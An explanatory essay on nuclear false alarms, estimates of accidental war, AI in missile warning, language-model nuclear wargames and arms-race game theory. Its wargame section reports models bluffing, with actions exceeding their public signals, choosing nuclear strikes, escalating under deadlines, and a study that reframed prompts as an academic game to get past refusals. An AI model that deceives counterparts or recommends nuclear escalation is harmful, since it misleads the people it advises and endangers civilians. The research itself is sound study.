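On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missile launches to the control center where Stanislav Petrov was on duty. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov decided that the warning was false mainly because a real attack would have used far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar later showed nothing. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* explains that clouds reflected light one after another, and the system mistook each reflection for a launch. The five reports had a common cause, so they did not confirm one another.

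The simple model includes only whether an alarm sounded. Relations between Moscow and Washington were extremely tense at the time, so the model would suggest that Petrov should have taken the alarm seriously. But Petrov also knew that the alarm showed only five missiles. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, and the satellites mistakenly show five missiles on 1 percent of days, then seeing five missiles is no evidence of attack, and a prior of 10 percent stays at 10 percent.

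The two cases support the model's account of how evidence should work, but they are a weak test of its most worrying prediction, which concerns a convincing false alarm in a severe crisis. The 1979 alarm looked like a real attack but came when Washington and Moscow were not in a direct confrontation, and the 1983 alarm came at a tense time but looked wrong. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), thinks the American false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Brown was more reassured by the episode and told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade.

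### Estimates of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to quantify the danger. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compare four policies, from waiting until missiles land to launching on warning. For each, they calculate the chance of an accidental strike and the chance that the country could not respond because its command system had failed or an attack had destroyed part of its forces. Launching earlier reduces the risk of being unable to respond but increases the risk of an accidental strike. Marsh's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), found that accidental war was not very probable with a policy of launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning.

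In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the danger during a crisis. They concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack. This estimate leaves out how often such crises happen, so it is not an annual risk.

Barrett and colleagues assume that officers take an average of about 3.5 minutes to explain a low-level alarm, with some alarms taking much longer. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes to decide, the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). That share is about 1 percent if leaders have 16 minutes, and about 40 percent if they have 3.25 minutes, the paper's best guess of the time American leaders would have in a submarine attack under launch on warning. Between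 1977 and 1983, the American system had from 43 to 255 low-level alarms a year, with a median of 149, or about 12 every 30 days.

Barrett and colleagues combine such numbers in a fault tree, a diagram of the events and failures that would have to occur together for a war to start. They draw a value for each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculate the annual risk, and repeat this 10,000 times.

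| Annual probability of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The first range runs from once in 5,000 years to about once in 14. The two means imply that about half of the risk comes from crises, although crises, at their assumed frequency and length, take up less than 0.2 percent of the time. That fits the Bayesian example and implies, very roughly, a one-in-three chance of war in each crisis.

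Much of the estimated risk depends on how leaders would react to a serious false alarm, and there is almost no evidence about that. The only known peacetime case is from 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and the leadership did not launch. From that one case, the method gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch. There are no cases from a crisis, so the method treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. If leaders would launch in response to only one serious peacetime alarm in a hundred, most of the estimated peacetime risk would disappear.

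The absence of war doesn't establish how large the risk is either. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only an annual risk above 8 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. They put less weight on the exact figures than on the ranges and the effects of policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be confident that the other was doing so, the median in the first row would fall from 0.009 to 0.003.

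### What AI could change

AI could change several numbers in these models, and not all in the same direction.

| Effect of AI | Number that moves | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Better at telling missiles from other objects | False-alarm rate | Down |
| Faster checking of alarms | Time to explain an alarm | Down |
| Same software or training data behind several sensors | Chance that sensors err together | Up |
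| Events absent from the training data | Real error rate compared with the tested one | Up |
| An adversary who fakes an attack | False-alarm rate | Up |
| An adversary who hides an attack | Detection rate | Down |
| Operators who defer to the machine | Share of its false alarms that people catch | Down |

A lower false-alarm rate makes each remaining false alarm more believable, so it can lead to more mistaken launches. If AI cuts the rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the prior needed for an alarm to pass the 0.8 threshold falls from 3.9 percent to 0.4 percent. A government that followed the rule strictly would have a tenth as many false alarms but would be willing to launch on them in many more situations. Its mistaken launches would become more frequent if days with a prior above 0.4 percent were more than ten times as common as days above 3.9 percent. It could avoid this by demanding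 more evidence than the rule requires.

Checking alarms faster looks like a more dependable benefit. If software halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, the share still unexplained after 3.25 minutes would fall from 40 percent to 16 percent. The gain would disappear if governments used the faster system to justify shorter deadlines.

Correlated errors remove much of the advantage of having two kinds of sensors. Suppose that one program interprets both satellite and radar data, and that when it misreads one, it has a 50 percent chance of misreading the other. If the prior probability of an attack is 0.1 percent, two alarms have about a 16 percent chance of being real. Officers who thought the sensors were independent would calculate 91 percent.

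No training set includes a real nuclear attack, and false alarms tend to come from things the designers did not expect, such as sunlight on clouds in 1983. A program might have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent in tests and 5 percent in strange conditions. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 10 percent before an alarm sounded in such conditions. If they trusted the test results, the alarm would make them 99 percent sure that an attack was under way, but the correct figure, using the 5 percent rate, would be 69 percent.

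Deliberate deception differs from ordinary error because the deceiver can choose when to act. A third country or a terrorist group might fake an attack during a crisis, when the prior probability of a real attack is already high. Schelling credits the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with analyzing how a third party could provoke a war between two others in this way. Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. A country planning a real attack would instead try to make its missiles look like something harmless.

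Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Suppose a system has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and its operators catch 90 percent of the false alarms, so the rate of uncaught false alarms is 0.1 percent. A new AI system halves the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent, but the operators trust it and catch only 20 percent of its false alarms. That raises the uncaught rate to 0.4 percent, four times what it was.

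### When two warning systems react to each other

A false alarm can also prompt a military response that the other side detects. In June 1980, a faulty computer at NORAD sent messages reporting 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see such an alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. A defense official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

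Suppose both sides begin with a prior of 0.1 percent and the first has a false alarm. Its estimate rises to 9 percent, so it puts its bombers on alert. The second side thinks such an alert is 20 times as likely before an attack as at other times, so its own estimate rises to 2 percent and it raises its alert too. If the first side then applies the same factor of 20 to the second side's alert, its estimate jumps from 9 to 66 percent. That is still below 0.8 but above 0.62, the critical risk for the owner of the tracked missile launchers.

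The last step is a mistake. The second side would have responded to the first side's alert whether or not it planned to attack, so its response is weak evidence of such a plan. An officer who remembered the order of events might realize this, but software trained on other data to interpret alerts would not account for it unless its designers had included its own side's actions among the inputs. This is a faster form of Schelling's multiplier, and it leaves less time for anyone to call.

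People who worry about such loops often cite the stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators found that a large automated sell order had set off rapid selling among other trading programs. The crash shows that programs following sensible rules can together produce an unintended result before people can step in.

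The comparison is weak evidence of how likely this is between nuclear forces. Trading programs were already connected and could trade without human approval, whereas a nuclear alert normally passes through people, and bombers and submarines take time to move. The comparison is also too reassuring in one respect, because a five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall and exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades. Two hostile governments have no shared exchange that can impose a pause, and they can't cancel a missile launch.

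### The debate over AI in early warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the main arguments for and against using AI in missile warning. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or spot a malfunctioning sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

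Checking for faults may be the best of these uses. In both 1979 and 1980, the computers failed while the sensors kept working, so a program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data could have flagged the error almost at once, without any assessment of Soviet intentions.

Agahi's main objection is that judging a threat requires understanding intentions. AI may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context to tell whether it is an attack. In the model's terms, the software would help with d and f but not with p. Combining everything in one system could even make the prior harder to handle. If the software's figure of 92 percent already reflects intelligence about rising tension, a president who takes it as a report from the sensors alone may count the tension twice.

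Agahi also warns against relying too much on automated systems, citing the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the military used AI to identify targets. The case is relevant to how carefully people check intelligence under pressure, but it is not evidence about the error rates of missile-warning software, which does a much narrower job.

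Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in American nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses, although work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. They welcome China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement would not prevent most of the errors described here, because a president who launches after a program misclassifies a cloud as a missile still controls the weapons. A narrower rule would allow AI to be used to discount an alarm, but never to raise one or make one more credible. This would lower the false-alarm rate but cause some real attacks to be missed, which is less dangerous for a country whose forces can survive a first strike.

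## Language models as players in simulated crises

In Ellsberg's matrix, each side's payoffs stay fixed while it weighs the risk of attack. The advice a government gets from a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers, may be less stable. It might change with the wording of the question, with a time limit, or by chance. Researchers can test how stable a model's preferences are by putting it through the same nuclear crisis a hundred times, which nobody can do with a cabinet.

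*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still help write the assessments and lists of options those humans read.

The first wargames of this kind appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but every model escalated early, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options.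 The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. None of the main 2026 studies includes a human comparison group.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One country had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

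On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent's honesty, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterward. Separating signals from actions let Payne measure bluffing. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the range, which includes nuclear threats and the first nuclear strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

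The models chose their actions from a 30-step version of Kahn's escalation ladder, a scale of increasingly violent moves. It runs from eight kinds of concession through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear threats, tactical (battlefield) nuclear strikes and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne gave each step a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions of the steps. The player who chose the higher-valued step gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game.

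At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

The 95 percent figure counts games, many of which had dozens of decisions. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose nuclear use in more than about 11 percent of its actions. Its main complaint is about accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a move up to three steps higher, never a lower one. This happened 46 times. Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because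 the simulation raised its less extreme choices to the top of the ladder. Payne's paper also reports this and treats it as evidence that GPT-5.2 was still trying to stop short of total war.

The game's scoring matters more than its accidents. A side that chose a lower step than its rival lost ground, and nuclear strikes destroyed forces but did not lower the score. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose the top step on the same turn. Threats to destroy cities gained less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Most clashes in Payne's game were not disastrous for the players, as they are in Chicken, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate.

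### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, open-ended | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Average value of actions, open-ended | 78 | 187 | 183 |
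| Average value of actions, deadline | 200 | 198 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Behind on the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," then struck and won. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that people approve of, gave the model a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out, though nobody outside the company can confirm this.

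A player with fixed preferences might also change its behavior as GPT-5.2 did. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate in later rounds. That threat disappears in a known last round, and players who anticipate this may defect earlier too. GPT-5.2's change is therefore weak evidence of unstable preferences, although its opponents' predictions, based on its earlier restraint, were badly wrong.

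Payne also acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story, because the open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the deadline games included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using four models in a simpler repeated game. War broke out in 65 percent of the baseline games, 42.5 percent of the games in which the models could communicate, and every game in which they knew there would be exactly ten rounds. So the deadline effect is probably real, at least in games where nothing that happens after the final round counts.

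### Credible threats and faster escalation

According to deterrence theory, two sides should act more cautiously when each believes the other's threats. Payne reports that in games where each model played itself, high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead.

| | Credibility of the two sides | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
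| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Each row is a single game, and the three games used different scenarios, so they can't show that credibility causes escalation. The two GPT-5.2 players also trusted each other's signals, yet they never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The pair with low credibility made a nuclear move soonest. The games do illustrate Payne's narrower point that the effect of being believed depends on what a side is believed to be committed to. Opponents believed GPT-5.2 when it signaled restraint, and they exploited that restraint.

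Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves. Axios and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), both present this as the response to nuclear use, but the figure also covers announcements and threats. For actual use, the paper reports 18 percent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, in another. All of these figures describe attempts to make an opponent back down in a conflict that has already begun, so they would not include a threat that deterred an opponent from making a move.

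### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested consistency more directly. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario offers five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

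Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of escalation responses for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, nuclear threats and use accounted for between 8 percent of responses for ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the large gap between this result and Payne's 95 percent arises because each of Payne's games included many decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of such games would include at least one. The way Payne's game rewarded escalation could plausibly account for much of the remaining gap.

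All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. Game theory allows a rational player to randomize, as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, but the payoffs determine the odds. In these runs, the researchers used a setting that makes a model's choice of words partly random, and nobody chose the resulting odds as a strategy.

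A small number of tests can also miss fairly common advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, there is a 33 percent chance that five independent runs will all miss it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

The models' choice of nuclear options depended more on which country was deciding than on the added sentences. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of responses when North Korea was deciding and 10 percent when the United States was. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Jensen and colleagues caution that the differences between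 countries are not necessarily bias, because some governments do threaten early nuclear use.

### Same payoffs, different words

Language can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenseless rival and win at once. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When its country was already winning, the rates were 40 percent and zero. With the English prompt for this second version, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent when the model was told to analyze only in English, and was 37 percent when it was told to analyze in Japanese.

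Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. One was GPT-5.2, which had been very passive in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent had made launching the winning move in every case, with no retaliation and no mention of civilians. He had also presented the decision as an academic game, because some models refused to answer when asked directly. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of how models would act in a real crisis. But the gap between languages is hard to explain with a payoff matrix, since the payoffs were the same.

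*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 safety dilemmas built around six basic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and filtered out weak ones. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast rushed to deploy.

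The score is the percentage of choices that lead to the best total result for both players. Each model played both sides.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 |
| Average of 15 models | 47 | 77 | 57 |

Defection is the dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a low cooperation score is rational by the standards of game theory. Gemini 3 Flash comes close to a textbook player, defecting when that is always the better choice and cooperating when it expects the other player to do the same. Claude's score of 98 percent suggests that its choices take into account the other side's welfare or consequences outside the payoff matrix. GPT-5.2 avoids a crash in Chicken but usually avoids the risk of cooperating in the stag hunt.

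These habits also depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, choices that were best for both players together became 10.6 percentage points less common on average. When given only the numbers, models defected in about 91 percent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. An analyst who tests a model on bare matrices could therefore misjudge how it would respond to a written briefing about the same conflict.

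The researchers also added institutions to the games. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with binding contracts. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, which is the right reply to a player who will certainly swerve, but they crashed when both sides had received that assurance and drove on.

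### The Heritage Foundation's hundred wars

Some analysts use simulations to argue for particular weapons. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026), a Heritage Foundation study, began with an exercise in which 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts played out a war over Taiwan. Keay and Peters then gave GPT-5.1 material from the exercise and a theoretical framework, and had the model control both the United States and China. They varied factors such as the strength of alliances and leaders' appetite for risk, and ran each version of the war 100 times.

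In the baseline, China won 32 percent of the runs and the United States 21 percent. When the United States had more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region, it won 35 percent and China 19 percent. In a third version, where the United States used nuclear weapons first, it won about a quarter of the runs, but 13.7 percent ended in a general nuclear exchange. Keay and Peters recommend a larger and more varied regional arsenal. They also want the United States to consider using nuclear weapons first, for example against Chinese troops on Taiwan's beaches.

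If the runs are independent, the 14-point rise in American victories has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 26 points. That range describes what GPT-5.1 would produce if someone ran the same simulation again, not how likely the United States is to win a war. A thousand more runs would measure the model's behavior more precisely, but they would all repeat any mistake it makes about Chinese leaders. The simulation is also not an independent test of the theory that a limited nuclear war can settle into "optimal instability," because the model received that theory before producing the wars, and Keay and Peters then sorted them into the theory's categories. The results can show that the theory is coherent enough to generate scenarios.

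In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay defends the simulations as a means of exploration, not prediction. Repeated runs can uncover paths to escalation that planners overlooked and make their assumptions easier to see. This is a reasonable use. The Heritage runs, for example, suggested that the United States might do better by not answering a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam in kind, and human experts could examine that idea on its merits. But the case for buying more weapons depends on comparing how often each side won, which treats the runs as predictions.

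### Objections and replies

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a nuclear war. They don't find the models' escalation surprising, because the classic texts of nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been published on how to accept defeat. They would rather use models to write scenarios and analyze notes for games with human players.

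Payne agrees that the simulation is mainly about machine psychology, but he also hopes that models could become a tool for studying crises once researchers know where their reasoning differs from human reasoning. His study can't show where they differ because it had no group of people playing the same game.

Payne's prompts also strongly encourage escalation. In one, failing to act first "means certain destruction," and in another, backing down will set off a wave of defections by allies. This makes it less remarkable that no model made a concession. Payne replies that all three models had the same instructions and still behaved very differently. Claude opened one game about an imminent attack by returning its forces to their starting positions, because it doubted the intelligence. These differences are good evidence that the prompts didn't dictate every move, but they don't show how often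 the models would have used nuclear weapons with more neutral prompts.

Models also gave unstable answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which uses real countries rather than invented ones like those in Payne's and Touchent's games. The benchmark's multiple-choice format also restricts the models' answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

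Newer models have already replaced the ones Payne tested, as he expected, so his exact rates are out of date. Results for one model also do not reliably predict the next model's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, GPT-4o cooperated 79 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 44 percent and GPT-5.2 59 percent. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score, so there is little reason to assume that more capable models will be more restrained.

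### What this means for command systems

No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that no one proposes doing so. His results therefore don't give the probability that AI would start a nuclear war. They are more relevant to software that summarizes a crisis, estimates what the enemy will do or ranks responses.

A model's advice may change if the prompt mentions a deadline, names a country or tells the model that its leaders expect to win, even when the missiles and the evidence are the same. Deadlines are the most worrying example, because leaders who receive a missile warning have only minutes to respond. Nobody has shown that a 15-turn limit in a game affects a model in the same way as a 15-minute limit in a command center, but a military could test this before using the model.

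Instability in a model's advice also makes it harder for a rival to estimate the chance of a strike. Moscow would learn little from knowing which model Washington uses if the model's advice depends on a secret prompt and varies from run to run. Washington might not know its own system's tendencies either if it had asked each question only once. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options and changing the countries. They also want militaries to test the complete system, including its documents and tools, since it may behave differently from the underlying model.

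How much a model's advice would affect a launch decision depends on who reads it. An experienced officer might ignore a reckless recommendation, or give it extra weight because its explanation was fluent. None of these studies gave a model's advice to a person who had to decide.

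## Games of nuclear arms building

A government decides how many weapons to build long before any crisis in which it might use them. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, published the first well-known model of arms building in 1919. It treats two rival arsenals as a mechanical system. Later analysts used game theory to study when rivals would choose to stop building.

### Richardson's equations

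Let x and y be the two countries' levels of arms. Richardson assumed that they change over time according to

dx/dt = m·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = n·x − b·y + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country adds weapons. The coefficients m and n measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arsenal. Fatigue, measured by a and b, is how much the expense of a country's existing weapons slows its buildup. The terms g and h represent grievance, the hostility that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

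The two arsenals stop changing when both left sides are zero. Solving for x gives

x = (b·g + m·h) / (a·b − m·n)

The balance is stable if the product of the two countries' fatigue coefficients, a·b, is greater than the product of their fear coefficients, m·n. In a hypothetical example, both countries have a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a grievance of 10.

| Reaction to the rival (m and n) | Level at which each arsenal settles |
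|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | No limit |

This is the same rule as in Schelling's model of warning systems, where a spiral dies out if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1. The table also shows that a race can be stable and still very expensive.

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay between a change in arms and the reaction to it. Even if a·b is greater than m·n, a long enough delay makes the arsenals swing around the balance instead of settling. They found that the longest delay at which the arsenals still settle is a third of the value given in an earlier analysis. If the example's time unit is a year, their formula puts this limit at about 1.05 years when m and n are 0.5 and 0.83 years when they are 0.9.

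The conclusion that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, even if both sides want it, is too strong. In the equations, each country reacts late to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's. If countries reacted late only to the rival's arsenal, the original condition would guarantee stability however long the delay was. Delayed reactions to one's own arsenal might represent factories that are slow to change their plans, but governments know what weapons they own.

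Richardson thought people were guided by fixed traditions and mechanical instincts, and his equations reflect this. Fearon (2011) points out in *Arming and Arms Races* that the states in these equations react automatically and never decide whether to build arms or attack. A country in Richardson's model can't consider whether its rival would stop building if it did, so the model can't explain why a country would sign or break a treaty.

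### Building as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each government would most like to build while its rival holds back, and would least like the reverse.

| | Column holds back | Column builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, both build. But governments write a new arms budget every year, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other build, and then builds forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. Permanent restraint is worth

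2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth 3 in the first period and 1 in every later one, or

3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good for a government as cheating if δ, the weight it gives next year's payoff relative to this year's, is 0.5 or more. A government with a lower δ will cheat.

This assumes that the rival notices at once and responds in the next period. If cheating takes k periods to detect, the cheater collects 3 for k periods before its payoff falls to 1. Restraint then lasts only if

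2 ≥ 3(1 − δ^k) + δ^k

which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so restraint survives a lag of six periods but not seven.

### What verification does

In this game, inspectors need only detect cheating early enough that the cheater's later losses exceed its early gains. On-site inspections and data exchanges, like those the now-expired New START treaty required, help by reducing k. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) similarly lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that make cooperation possible.

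Verification also reduces how much trust a government needs. Suppose Row assigns probability q to Column holding back as long as Row does, and probability 1 − q to Column building from the start. With δ = 0.9 and a lag of one period, the payoffs over the whole rivalry are ordered as in a stag hunt: 20 for joint restraint, 12 for cheating a restrained rival, 10 for mutual building, and 9 for being cheated. With a lag of k periods, Row should hold back if q is at least (1 − δ^k)/δ^k.

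| Periods to detect cheating | Value of cheating a restrained rival | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 15.4 | 37% |
| 6 | 19.4 | 88% |
| 7 | 20.4 | No amount is enough |

So a government with good inspectors can afford to sign a treaty with a rival it thinks will probably cheat.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If each period has a 5 percent chance of a false report of cheating, and either side responds to a report by building forever, the agreement will last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheats. A shorter punishment would do less damage, as long as it still outweighed the gain from cheating. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson compare negotiation with unilateral restraint and tacit bargaining when intelligence is imperfect, because the best approach also depends on what the two sides want.

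Fearon's more basic objection to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is that every period starts from the same position. Real weapons accumulate, and their owner can use them. A country that has built secretly for six years may be able to attack before its rival can punish it, so the six-period limit is probably too long.

In Fearon's model, each of two states decides every period whether to build one unit of arms and then, after seeing whether the other has built, whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has a large enough advantage in arms. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs a ratio of 3 to 1 to win, at three if it needs 1.5 to 1, and at eleven if it needs 1.1 to 1. They may instead fight at the outset if reaching a stable level would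 cost too much.

The stable level rises with the number of units a state can add before its rival reacts. By the same arithmetic, if a state could secretly add six units instead of one, the stable level at a ratio of 1.5 to 1 would rise from three units to thirteen. Stability therefore requires larger arsenals when verification is poor, even if nobody cheats, and deeper cuts require faster detection.

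Fearon's rule for victory suits tanks better than nuclear missiles. If enough warheads would survive to retaliate, a 3 to 1 advantage would not bring a meaningful victory, and the two sides could stop building much earlier.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both governments want to get ahead. Jervis was more interested in governments that would be content to stay level but can't be sure of each other's intentions. They face the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

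Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 about a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo described what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. It omitted the possibility that neither would build, which is the best outcome in a stag hunt.

The payoff for restraining alone, S, matters a great deal because a state that can survive a rival's head start can wait to see what the rival does. Opponents and supporters of a crash program to build the American hydrogen bomb disagreed about S. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, and supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic.

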